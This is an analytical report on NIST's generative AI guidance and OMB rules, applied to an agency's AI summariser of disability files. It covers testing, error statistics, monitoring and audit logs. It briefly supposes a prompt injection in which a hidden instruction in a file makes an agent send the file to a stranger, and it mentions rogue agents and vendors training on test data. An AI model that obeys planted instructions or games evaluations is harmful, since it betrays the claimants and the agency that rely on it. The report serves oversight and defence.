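Few agencies build every part of a text system themselves. The summariser might use one company's software to turn scanned pages into text, another's to find relevant passages and a third's language model to write the draft. NIST warns that faults may be hard to trace to one component when a system has many from third parties. If a draft dates an injury to 2012 instead of 2021, the scanning software may have misread the page or the model may have swapped the digits. The agency can tell which happened only if it kept the text that passed between the components.

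Checking what AI suppliers provide was already hard, and generative AI makes it harder. NIST gives three reasons: training data may be too large for people to vet, foundation models are so hard to train that many products reuse a few of them, and suppliers may build generative AI into many other devices and services. The tests that buyers use to compare models can also contain wrong answers. Several suggested actions therefore deal with suppliers and contracts. In GV-6.2-006, NIST also suggests that organisations plan and test a fallback, which may mean doing the work by hand.

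### How the suggested actions work

NIST arranges the actions in tables, one for each subcategory it covers. The action prefixes GV, MP, MS and MG stand for the four functions, and an action's number does not indicate its priority. NIST lists one or more of the twelve risks beside each action. Below each table, it lists the kinds of work the table covers, such as AI development, procurement or TEVV.

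| Function | Subcategories in the AI RMF | Subcategories with actions | Suggested actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 15 | 58 |
| Map | 18 | 9 | 39 |
| Measure | 22 | 16 | 72 |
| Manage | 13 | 9 | 43 |
| **Total** | **72** | **49** | **212** |

No agency should try to do all 212 actions. NIST says that not every action applies to every actor, and an action relevant to a model's developer may not be relevant to an organisation that deploys it. For example, action MS-2.11-005 is to assess how much of the training data is synthetic. An agency that rents a commercial model cannot do that itself, but it can ask the supplier. A sensible first step is therefore to remove the actions that only a developer could carry out.

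The agency can then select measures by risk and by setting. GovCIO Media's *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption* quotes Martin Stanley, a NIST researcher who worked on the Profile, as saying that organisations must choose measures that fit their "mission, stakeholder needs and risk tolerance". Stanley distinguishes what a system does from the field where it is used. Summarising public comments and summarising disability files are the same task for a model, but omitting a sentence from a disability file is far more likely to leave someone without an income.

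An agency that selects actions by risk tag alone can miss relevant ones. In MS-4.2-004, NIST suggests recording the cases in which people override the system, which is some of the best evidence on whether they are reviewing its work. NIST tags this action only with "information integrity" because it also involves checking whether the overrides are related to content provenance. An agency that searched only for the "human-AI configuration" tag would miss it.

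This freedom also lets an agency pick the easy actions. NIST does not ask for a list of rejected actions with reasons, though it does ask organisations, in Measure 1.1 of the AI RMF, to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. Listing the rejected actions and the reasons would make an agency's selection much easier to review.

### Gaps in coverage

The Profile's working group limited itself to four subjects, one of which was content provenance. As a result, 41 of the Profile's 212 actions, almost a fifth, mention provenance or "digital content transparency". Many of these concern watermarks, signatures and other ways to show where content came from and whether a machine made it.

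For most internal analysis, the Profile has too much on labelling and too little on the content itself. Provenance tools help a newspaper decide whether a photograph is real, but an official who opens a draft from an AI summariser already knows that a model wrote it. The official needs to know which source page supports each sentence. Provenance tools may still be useful for documents the office receives, since a claimant could submit a doctor's letter that a chatbot wrote.

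The Profile lists no actions for twenty-three subcategories, including two that are especially important for government. Under Map 3.5, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and under Measure 2.4 they should monitor a system in production. These are the closest matches to two of OMB's seven minimum practices, so an agency looking to the Profile for help with those practices will find none in the most obvious places. The Profile also lists no actions for Manage 1.1, which covers deciding whether a system achieves its purpose and should go ahead.

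Other parts of the Profile partly address monitoring and oversight. MG-4.1-002 suggests processes for monitoring a system after deployment, particularly for confabulation, and GV-6.2-004 calls for continuous monitoring of third-party systems. MG-3.2-006 proposes real-time monitoring that alerts a person, but only for characteristics related to content provenance. The Profile offers less on oversight. The five actions under Govern 3.2 cover topics such as independent evaluations, acceptable use and user feedback, but none describes what a reviewer should check before approving a draft. If NIST dropped Govern 3.2 in its revision of the AI RMF, even these actions would lose the subcategory they fall under.

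NIST can reasonably answer this criticism by pointing out that it wrote the Profile as a companion to the AI RMF and states that the AI RMF and the Playbook already apply to generative systems. An agency that treats the Profile as a complete set of requirements is therefore misusing it. Map 3.5 covers the summariser whether or not the Profile mentions that subcategory, and NIST says it may add the missing subcategories later.

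The answer is right about scope but gives an agency little practical help. Map 3.5 is a single sentence, and the Playbook's suggestions are for AI in general. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) also lets organisations choose among the subcategories, so the guidance allows an agency to skip any that the Profile doesn't address.

### NIST's work on agents

The Profile also predates the wide use of agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, such as searching records, filling in forms and sending messages. It mentions "autonomous agents" once, in a list of security threats under MS-2.7-001. An agent version of the summariser might detect that a hospital record is missing, request it and book a medical examination. A hidden instruction in a file could then make the system act, for example by sending the file to a stranger, before any official had read anything.

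NIST has since begun several projects on agents. In February, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which supports industry standards and open protocols and funds research on how an agent proves its identity. NIST also asked for comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series, continued that work in October. Identity matters for public decisions because an agency needs to know whether an official or an agent changed a file, and on whose authority.

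A second project adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines a control overlay as a fully specified set of controls, tailored from a standard baseline. The proposed use cases for overlays include language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. Federal agencies must already use the catalogue to secure their information systems, so an overlay could affect them more directly than the voluntary AI RMF does.

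NIST has made the most progress on attacks and incidents. According to its bulletin (NIST, 2026), the draft classification of attacks that Hamin and colleagues published in November concentrates on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. In October, NIST and two security agencies, CISA and the NSA, issued ten voluntary practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

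When NIST wrote the Profile, it observed that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. It returned to the subject in May 2026 at a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the remaining work, including collecting evidence and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. An agency that found a hidden instruction in one claimant's file would need both, because its supplier and other agencies might be facing the same attack.

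Most of this work concerns security. It will help an agency control what an agent can reach, but it will do little to help it judge whether the agent's analysis is any good. An unofficial reference page, *NIST AI 600-1*, reported in spring 2026 that NIST had announced no version of the Profile for agents. The same page describes AI 800-4, a NIST report from March on gaps in monitoring AI after deployment, the largest being in human factors. If that description is accurate, NIST has begun to address the subject that the Profile passed over under Measure 2.4.

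### Eight actions for the case-file summariser

An agency with a rented model, sensitive files and an official who signs each decision could start with these eight.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for performance and use them in the decision to deploy. | NIST sets no pass mark. An agency that waits for the test results before choosing one can choose a mark the system has already met. |
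| GV-1.6-003 | Consider recording the underlying model, its version, known issues and oversight roles in the inventory. | If drafts get worse in June, the agency can see whether the supplier changed the model in May. |
| MP-2.3-001 | Compare output with known correct answers, using several methods. | Experienced officials can summarise a sample of files by hand. The comparison shows what the model left out, which checking its citations cannot. |
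| MS-2.5-003 | Verify the sources and citations in the output, before deployment and afterwards. | An invented medical finding can decide a claim, and opening the cited page is a cheap way to catch one. |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system, including for prompt injection. | Claimants, doctors and employers all supply documents, so the agency does not control what the model reads. |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure performance across groups of people. | A good average can hide poor summaries of translated records or of files from badly equipped clinics. |
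| MS-4.2-004 | Record and study the cases in which people override the system. | If officials almost never change a draft, either the drafts are excellent or nobody is reading the files. The agency needs to find out which. |
| MG-4.1-002 | Set up monitoring after deployment and evaluate whether it works. | Files, medical practice and the model itself will change after the first tests. This action also covers part of the gap at Measure 2.4. |

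At a minimum, the agency would have to add its own check that each draft separates information in the file from the model's inferences. It would also have to write a procedure for the official's review under Map 3.5, starting with which pages the official must read before signing.

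## What must a system show before officials rely on its output?

An official who relies on a draft finding assumes that the system does the right job, keeps doing it and rarely makes serious mistakes. An agency must test each assumption separately. The AI RMF defines the qualities to test for, and M-25-21 requires testing for high-impact AI. The agency still has to decide how many cases to test and what it can conclude from the results.

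### Validity, reliability, accuracy and robustness

A system is valid if it can be shown to meet the requirements of a specific use, and reliable if it keeps performing as required. According to NIST, accuracy and robustness contribute to validity. Accuracy is how close results are to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". Robustness, or generalisability, is a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances.

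A system can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the agency requires its case-file summariser to list every diagnosis in a file, and it does so without failure for a year. The summariser is reliable because it performs as required. But a diagnosis rarely settles a disability claim. The official also needs to know what the claimant can still do, since one person with arthritis may work full time while another cannot hold a pen. If the summariser leaves this out, it is not valid for deciding claims, and more testing against the same requirement would not reveal the problem.

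The phrase "accepted as being true" matters in the definition of accuracy because nobody has a perfect reading of a 400-page file. The best available substitute is probably a reading that two experienced officials reach independently.

NIST says that measures of accuracy should consider false positives, false negatives and how well people and the system perform together. For the summariser, a false positive might be a physical limitation that the file does not support, which can lead to a claim being wrongly granted. A false negative might be a limitation that the draft omits, which can lead to a wrongful denial. An overall accuracy of 98% does not show which error is more common.

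Robustness matters when files are unusual, such as when a clinic sends handwritten notes. NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. If an agency adjusts its instructions until the model summarises typed hospital records perfectly, the summaries of handwritten notes may get worse. NIST also expects a robust system to limit harm in unexpected settings. If the summariser can't read 30 pages of a file, it should report that instead of drafting a finding from the rest.

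### What the agency has to demonstrate

Under Measure 2.5, the agency demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents the conditions in which its evidence for this no longer applies. Three other subcategories support Measure 2.5.

Measure 2.3 calls for measuring performance in conditions similar to deployment. The test files should therefore come from the agency's real caseload, including crooked scans, and run through the same software the agency will use in deployment. In the Profile, NIST suggests checking claims about a model's capabilities with empirically validated methods (MS-2.3-002) and sharing the results with the people who approve its release (MS-2.3-003). It also suggests considering scores on standard tests (benchmarks) when choosing a model to build on. These can help an agency draw up a shortlist.

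In MS-2.5-001, NIST advises against extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". One of its examples is the professional licensing exam. A model can pass a medical exam by answering short questions that supply the relevant facts, but a summariser has to find the relevant facts in hundreds of pages. An official's own trial is no better as evidence, because if a system gets 4% of drafts wrong, a trial of ten drafts will contain no errors about two-thirds of the time.

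Measure 2.13 concerns the quality of the measurements. NIST suggests modelling the errors in each metric to demonstrate "construct validity", meaning that the metric captures the concept it is supposed to measure. For example, a draft could score 100% on the share of citations that lead to an existing page and still omit the report needed to decide the claim.

The people who grade the drafts also make mistakes. If they miss a third of the errors and find six, the drafts contain about nine. An agency can estimate the share they miss by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the graders find.

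The fourth subcategory, Measure 2.4, covers monitoring once the system is in use.

### Finding confabulation

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from patterns in its training data. NIST calls confabulation "a natural result" of this design, since a likely sentence can be false. For example, many files about back injuries mention a scan, so a model may write that a scan confirmed a claimant's injury when the claimant never had a scan.

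NIST's definition of confabulation also covers output that departs from the supplied material or contradicts the system's earlier statements in the same context. It does not clearly cover omissions, so an agency that counts only confabulations could miss a draft that leaves out the most important report, even though every sentence in it is true.

NIST considers confabulation particularly relevant to long, open-ended answers and to fields that demand expertise or knowledge of the context. Draft disability findings fit both descriptions. The Profile gives a similar example, in which a confabulated summary of patient records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. NIST also noted in 2024 that studies had found legal confabulations pervasive in the leading models of the time. Newer models have since replaced those, so the finding is a reason to test current systems but a poor estimate of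 their error rate.

Three of the Profile's suggested actions involve checking the text directly, and each can miss errors that another would find.

| Check | What the tester does | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (MS-2.5-003) | Opens every page that the draft cites | Invented pages and misreported evidence | Statements without a citation, and omissions |
| Fact-checking (MP-2.3-003) | Looks in the file for support for every statement | Unsupported statements, including conclusions that combine several documents | Omissions |
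| Comparison with known answers (MP-2.3-001) | Compares the draft with findings that officials wrote from the same file | Omissions and wrong conclusions | Details outside those findings, and errors the officials made too |

The comparison takes the most work. If two officials each spend two hours on each of 300 files, the agency needs 1,200 hours to prepare the answers. That is less than 1% of the 150,000 hours that the summariser might save in a year, so lack of time is a weak excuse for skipping the comparison. NIST also mentions automated evaluation. A second language model could check far more drafts than people can, but the agency would first have to compare its ratings with those of human graders.

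Testers should also include files in which the answer is missing. For example, two systems might each report the correct date of injury in 90 of 100 files, where the other ten files contain no date. The first system invents a date in all ten. The second invents a date in one and reports that it found none in each of the other nine. A score that counts only correct dates is 90% for both, but the first system misleads the official ten times as often. Reporting the gap also prompts the official to look for the missing evidence or request it.

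The AI RMF provides a basis for this kind of test. NIST asks organisations to document a system's "knowledge limits" (Map 2.2) and to show that it can fail safely when it operates beyond them (Measure 2.6). The agency should also count the times the system reports a gap that isn't there, because a summariser that keeps declining to answer doesn't save any work.

### Testing a vendor's model from outside

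An agency that rents a commercial model usually can't inspect its code, parameters or training data. OMB still requires such agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it, using methods that don't need this access.

The agency can query the service and observe the outputs. It sends in the test files and grades the drafts that come back. It can also change one thing at a time to see what affects the result:

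- Running the same file ten times shows whether the drafts agree with one another.
- Changing a date in a doctor's letter shows whether the draft follows the evidence.
- Putting the pages in a different order shows whether the model neglects documents in the middle of a long file.
- Replacing the claimant's name shows whether the name influences the finding.

The other method is to give the vendor evaluation data and get the results back. This takes less work, but the vendor then has the test data. OMB separately encourages agencies to check that vendors don't train their systems directly on known test data, because such a system can appear accurate in tests and perform worse in use. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the correct answers to itself and holding back a second set of files. If the system scores 99% on the files the vendor has seen and 94% on comparable files the vendor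 hasn't seen, the agency should rely on the lower figure. Both methods normally expose medical records to the vendor, so the contract has to restrict what the vendor does with them.

Test results also need a baseline. OMB requires the impact assessment to compare the expected benefit with existing agency processes, and NIST says that systems meant to assist or replace people need a human baseline, though it admits that one is difficult to establish. If unaided officials misread 3% of files, a summariser that misreads 2% may be an improvement, but it may also make stranger mistakes that officials are less likely to notice. The most useful comparison is between officials working with the summariser and officials working without it, because that is the choice the agency faces.

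### What 300 test files can show

Suppose the agency draws 300 files at random from its caseload, and graders find a material error, one that could change the decision, in six of the drafts. The observed error rate is 2%. Another random sample of 300 might have had three such drafts or eleven, so the agency also needs a range for the true rate.

A standard way to calculate one is the Wilson interval. For x errors in n cases, let p = x/n and let z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The two limits are:

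(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 300, this becomes (0.0264 ± 0.0171) ÷ 1.0128, or about 0.9% to 4.3%. At 100,000 cases a year, the agency should expect between about 900 and 4,300 wrong drafts. The 95% figure means that if the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated would contain the true rate.

A perfect score also leaves room for many errors. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 files is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which would still allow 1,000 wrong drafts a year.

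| Test result | Observed rate | Range for the true rate | Wrong drafts in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 errors in 300 | 2% | 0.9% to 4.3% | 900 to 4,300 |
| 60 errors in 3,000 | 2% | 1.6% to 2.6% | 1,600 to 2,600 |
| No errors in 300 | 0% | Up to about 1% | Up to 1,000 |
| No errors in 3,000 | 0% | Up to about 0.1% | Up to 100 |

The ranges in the first two rows have lower and upper limits, while those in the last two have only upper limits.

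Small tests often miss rare errors. If the summariser invents a medical finding in one file in 1,000, a test of 300 files will miss the error about 74% of the time. An agency that cares most about invented findings should test more files or check for them separately on a larger sample.

The range also affects how an agency applies its threshold for deployment (GV-1.3-002). If the agency allows material errors in at most 3% of drafts, a system with material errors in six of 300 drafts passes based on its observed rate of 2%, but the true rate could be above 4%. If the agency wants the upper end of the range to be below 3%, it can accept no more than three drafts with material errors in 300. The agency should choose between these rules before the test, because this system passes only under the first.

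Results for smaller groups are even less certain. If 30 of the 300 files contain translated records and one of those drafts has an error, the range for the error rate in translated files is 0.6% to 17%. That is too wide to show whether claimants with translated records fare worse. To find out, the agency would have to select extra translated files and then weight the results so that the extra files don't distort the overall rate.

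All these calculations assume that the test files are a random sample of the files the system will process, that the graders find every material error, and that the model stays the same. A sample drawn from a single regional office with well-kept files would not be random in this sense, and no formula could correct for that.

### What a benchmark score measures

NIST's statistical guidance AI 800-3, released in February 2026, addresses a similar problem with published test scores. The accompanying announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. An agency needs to know generalised accuracy because it already has the answers for its 300 test files and wants to predict the results for the other files.

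Generalised accuracy is a model's accuracy across all the questions a benchmark could have included. It is more uncertain than accuracy on the benchmark itself, which contains only some of those questions. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. An agency that chooses a model for its slightly higher score may therefore be paying for a difference that would disappear with other questions.

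NIST illustrated its methods with results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). It compared simple averages with a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. According to NIST, the mixed model can estimate generalised accuracy correctly and measure the uncertainty more efficiently, but it relies on more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

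Two of the findings are useful even to an agency that never uses the method. The first is that models' consistency can vary by task. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. The models tended to give consistent results when they answered the same table question repeatedly, but NIST found more inconsistency between attempts on the logic questions.

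The summariser's 2% error rate could likewise have different causes. The summariser might fail on the same 2% of files every time, perhaps those with handwritten notes. In that case, the agency could send those files straight to an official. Or it might have a 2% chance of failing on any file. Comparing two summaries of each file would then expose many of the errors, because the second summary would seldom repeat a mistake in the first. An agency that runs each test file only once can't tell which is happening.

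NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. It suggests that people and models may get different questions wrong, or that the labels may be inaccurate. Officials should therefore be wary of testing a model only on files they consider hard, because it might fail on a short file that any trainee could summarise.

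### Monitoring after deployment

A test before launch covers one version of the system and one set of files. For high-impact AI, OMB therefore requires monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data, or the way people use it. OMB also requires agencies to plan for reassessment after significant modifications, including updates that make earlier evaluations misleading. A vendor's new model could easily be such an update, so the agency has to know when the vendor changes the model.

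A monthly sample of 300 drafts can miss a large rise in the error rate. At an error rate of 2%, the agency would expect about six errors in the sample. If it investigated whenever it found twelve or more, it would raise a false alarm in about one month in 50. But if the true rate doubled to 4%, it would notice in only about half of the months, and in each month it missed the change, the system would produce more than 300 wrong drafts. A larger sample would help, as would combining the results of several months.

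Graders need to see the model's original drafts. If they see only versions that officials have corrected, they will undercount the model's errors. The agency also has to keep its earlier test results to recognise a decline in performance.

In MG-4.1-004, NIST suggests active learning techniques for finding cases in which a model fails, which could mean sending the most doubtful drafts to a grader. This helps find errors, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they occur because the doubtful drafts are not typical. An agency should also keep its random sample. For AI 800-4, its report on monitoring, NIST drew on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research.

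### NIST's new test guidance and platform

NIST has also begun to give more practical advice on designing tests. In January 2026, it announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It deals only with automated benchmarks. NIST considers these useful when time or expertise is short, but unable to meet every objective. It expects to produce guidelines on other types of evaluation.

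In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers drew on their work on AI agents to argue that accuracy alone is too narrow an objective and that evaluators should also measure reliability. This objection applies to the summariser too. An official who asks for the same draft twice and receives opposite findings has good reason to distrust both, even if the system's average score is high.

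Agencies that want to build their own tests may find a later draft more useful. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the "TEVV-Athlon", a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The system takes a series of tests that measure different qualities. For the summariser, one test might measure omissions, another its response to missing evidence and a third its handling of poor scans.

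NIST's ARIA programme tests performance in varied real-world conditions. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the pilot focuses on language models and combines expert annotation with feedback from people who try the models. This approach could reveal problems that a fixed set of questions misses, such as officials misunderstanding a correct summary.

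In July 2026, NIST launched its own platform, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which provides exclusive data for grading models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data, which NIST does not intend for training. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) explains that keeping the data hidden should give more objective results than public benchmarks, whose questions a model may have encountered before.

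The platform won't yet help an agency choose a summariser, because its first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, with more to follow, according to Defense One (2026). The benchmarks in AI 800-3 do not contain benefits files either. An agency can still use hidden test data, but it has to supply the files and the correct answers itself.

### Who should set the acceptable error rate?

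NIST and OMB both leave each agency to decide whether 2% is good enough. OMB tells agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but does not define that level. It asks only that risk management be proportionate to the anticipated risk.

There are good reasons not to set one figure for the whole government. NIST's reason is that tolerable risk depends on the use. A fixed limit could also exclude a system that makes fewer errors than the existing process. For example, a 1% limit would rule out a system that gets 2% of cases wrong, even if the officials it assists get 5% wrong without it. Agencies could also meet a fixed limit by defining "material error" narrowly, and NIST warns that people can oversimplify or game measurements of risk.

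The main objection is that the agency choosing the limit also gains from a lenient one, which saves staff time, while claimants bear most of the harm from wrong decisions. People with similar claims in two programmes could also face very different risks without knowing it. Small agencies may lack the statisticians to choose a limit sensibly, and the public can't easily challenge a limit that an agency has never published.

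These objections are stronger against letting each agency choose how it measures and reports errors than against letting it choose the error rate it will accept. Differences between programmes can justify different error rates, but they hardly explain why one agency should report a range and another only an average. OMB could require every agency to define a material error, set its threshold and choose a sample size before testing begins. The agency would then publish the result, with its range, next to the error rate of the process the system is meant to improve.

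## What record must a system leave so that others can check it?

A claimant who appeals a denial, or an auditor who reviews it two years later, needs to know what happened in that particular file, which the case-file summariser's overall error rate does not show. NIST does not list auditability among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but an agency can derive the requirement from what NIST writes about accountability, transparency and explanation.

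NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* treats transparency as a precondition for accountability. Transparency extends from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system and use its output, and how and when they made those decisions. NIST adds that people often need such information to get redress for incorrect output, and that explainable systems are easier to document and audit. Together, these points amount to a requirement to keep records from which someone who had no part in a decision can establish what the system did, who was responsible and whether the evidence supported the result.

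### What happened, how and why

NIST distinguishes three kinds of questions that someone might ask about a draft finding such as "The claimant can lift no more than 10 pounds."

Transparency concerns what happened. The records might show that a particular version of the model wrote the sentence on 3 June and cited page 140, and that a named official accepted the sentence.

Explainability concerns how the system reached its result. Fully explaining a language model's result would require tracing the calculation through billions of numerical parameters, which researchers can do only in part.

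Interpretability concerns why the system produced the sentence and what it means to the user. The official needs to know whether 10 pounds is a limit that a doctor measured or the claimant's own estimate. The official also needs to know what follows from it. Under Social Security rules a person with this limit may still be fit for sedentary work, so the sentence could decide the claim. (Many AI researchers use "interpretability" for the study of a model's inner workings, which NIST calls explainability.)

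An audit depends mainly on transparency. If page 140 gives the limit as 50 pounds, the auditor has found an error without knowing how the model made it. Explainability matters more afterwards, when the agency tries to prevent the same error in other files.

### Records about the system

The AI RMF addresses this subject mainly in Measures 2.8 and 2.9. Under Measure 2.8, organisations examine and document risks to transparency and accountability. An agency could meet this measure by documenting that its supplier's model is opaque, and then use the model anyway. Under the more demanding Measure 2.9, the organisation explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context.

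In the Profile's suggested action MS-2.9-002, NIST lists details to document about a model, including its proposed use, assumptions, limitations, training methods and evaluation data. An agency that rents a model can describe its own use and tests, but it has to get the rest from the supplier. The agency should record which details the supplier refused to give, since a blank entry could also mean that nobody asked.

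In GV-1.6-003, NIST suggests that an agency's inventory of AI systems record the model's version and known issues, where data came from, how the agency accesses the model, and any special considerations for personal or privileged data. The agency should also keep old entries with their dates, because an inventory usually describes only the present. If staff overwrite the entry with each update, an auditor in 2028 can't tell which version drafted a finding in 2026.

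The same auditor would want the test results for that version. In GV-1.5-003, NIST suggests a retention policy that preserves the history of testing, but doesn't specify how long to keep it. A sensible minimum is to keep the results for as long as anyone can challenge a decision that relied on the tested version. The agency should also keep the instructions it gave to the people who graded the test drafts. NIST suggests documenting instructions for data annotators and red-teamers (MS-2.8-002), and the same reason applies to graders. If the graders weren't told to count omissions, a 2% error rate may cover only false statements.

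### The impact assessment

M-25-21 requires part of this documentation for high-impact AI. An agency must complete a seven-part impact assessment before deployment, and OMB expects the agency to update it periodically.

| Part | What OMB requires | What the summariser's assessment might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | The intended purpose and expected benefit, compared with existing processes | Reading time and error rates with and without the drafts |
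| Data and capability | A summary of the data behind the system and its fitness for the purpose | The supplier's account of its training data, and the agency's account of its test files |
| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with plans to reduce harm | Wrongful denials, exposure of medical records, and delays if officials keep working unaided |
| Reassessment | A schedule, and procedures for significant modifications | A review every six months and whenever the supplier changes the model |
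| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | Licence fees and graders' time, set against officials' hours |
| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | A concern that the test included too few handwritten records |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person accepting the risk | The name of the official who runs the benefits programme |

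The last two parts are the most useful for accountability. The agency must include the reviewer's comments in the assessment and share them with the person who accepts the risk. That person can sign without resolving the concern about handwritten records, but can't later claim they didn't know about it. OMB encourages agencies to have the risk accepted by an official who answers for the programme's results, which makes it harder to treat a bad outcome as a purely technical failure.

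The assessment also has weaknesses as a record. The reviewer works for the same agency and can't veto the system. OMB accepts "qualitative analysis" in place of metrics for the expected benefit, so an agency could predict better service without giving a number. M-25-21 does not require the agency to publish the assessment, although OMB can ask for evidence that the agency carried it out. Most importantly, the assessment describes the system as a whole, so an appeals officer could read all of it and still not know why one claimant's finding was wrong.

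### What an auditor asks for

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal programmes for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) framework sets out 31 practices under the principles of governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, it lists questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview, so agencies can use the framework to prepare for an audit.

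GAO suggests that auditors who follow the framework check an agency's reported results by running test cases through the models to see whether the results recur. To check monitoring, they collect change logs and ask how often the agency updated the system and why. To check human supervision, they collect the written procedures and information about how work is divided between people and the system, and ask how far the agency has followed its procedures. They need records from real cases to answer that last question, because a policy document doesn't show what the agency did.

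Experts at a forum that GAO drew on wanted agencies to give outside assessors a copy of the model or its code, but an agency that rents its model usually has neither. If the supplier still offers the same version, an auditor can rerun it on a file to see what it can write. The wording may differ from the first run, however, so only a saved draft shows what the official read.

### Reconstructing one sentence

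Suppose a signed finding states, "The claimant can stand for six hours in a working day (page 212)." The agency denies the claim, and the claimant appeals because page 212, a doctor's report, gives the limit as two hours. An auditor with only the finding and the file would probably conclude that the model had misread the page, but could reach a different conclusion with a fuller log.

| Log entry | What the agency saves | What the auditor learns here |
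|---|---|---|
| Source page | The file and page numbers, with a digital fingerprint of the scanned image | The system read the same page 212 that the claimant has. |
| Extracted text | The words that the scanning software took from the page | The software read "two hours" correctly. |
| Prompt | The agency's standing instructions, their version and anything the official typed | The instructions did not favour one doctor over another. |
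| Retrieved text | Every passage that the search software passed to the model | Page 212 is included. Page 305, a later examination, is missing. |
| Model version | The supplier's identifier, the settings and the time | The agency had tested this version. |
| Original draft | The model's text before anyone changed it | The model wrote "two hours" and cited page 212. |
| Edits | Each change, with its author, time and reason | The official found page 305, changed "two" to "six" and forgot to change the citation. |
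| Approver | The name of the person who signed, and the time | The official who made the edit also approved the finding. |

The model's account of page 212 was accurate. The search software missed the later examination, and the official corrected the finding but left a misleading citation. The agency should fix the search and the citation, and the appeal can focus on whether the later examination deserves more weight. If the agency had replaced the model instead, the search software would have kept missing pages.

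Neither NIST nor OMB prescribes this log. In the closest provision, MS-2.8-003, NIST suggests documenting each time a person or system generates, modifies or shares content, to provide a "tamper-proof history". M-25-21 requires proper documentation of high-impact systems and their use, but asks for processes that enable traceability only "where possible". OMB defines traceability, in a footnote on agency AI strategies, as the ability to track and internally audit datasets, so an agency could meet that definition without being able to reconstruct any finding.

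An agency can make tampering with a log easy to detect, although preventing it completely is difficult. Software computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and stores it in the next one. If someone later alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the stored one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the agency should regularly send the latest one to another office, such as its inspector general. This method can reveal changes to existing entries, but not whether an official entered a false reason for an edit.

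### What federal records law preserves

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep adequate documentation of their decisions. In August 2026, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explained how this duty applies to AI. Fischer (2026), the acting chief records officer, states in a covering memo of the same title that the guidance covers only records law and doesn't set policy on AI governance, privacy or security.

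According to the National Archives, whether using an AI platform creates a federal record depends on what the agency does with the prompts and outputs. They are likely to be records if the agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business. If an employee asks a chatbot some preliminary questions and never uses the answers, they probably are not records.

The signed disability finding is clearly a record, and the agency must keep it for as long as it would keep a finding that a person drafted unaided. It is less certain that the agency must keep the rest of the log.

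The National Archives does not treat an audit trail as a record merely because an agency retains it in the AI system. The trail becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. But an agency often doesn't learn that it needs to investigate until a claimant appeals months later, and by then it may have deleted the trail. A prompt history that exists only on a supplier's platform may also fall outside the Act, because the agency has not necessarily "received" it.

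The third concerns intermediary records, which the guidance describes as records used in creating a later one. It says agencies may destroy them once the later record exists, but the rule behind the guidance is stricter. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) excludes anything the agency needs as evidence of decision-making, and it lets agencies destroy other intermediary records only once the later record exists and they no longer need the earlier ones for business. An agency that relied on the guidance's description alone might delete the retrieved text and the original draft as soon as the official signs.

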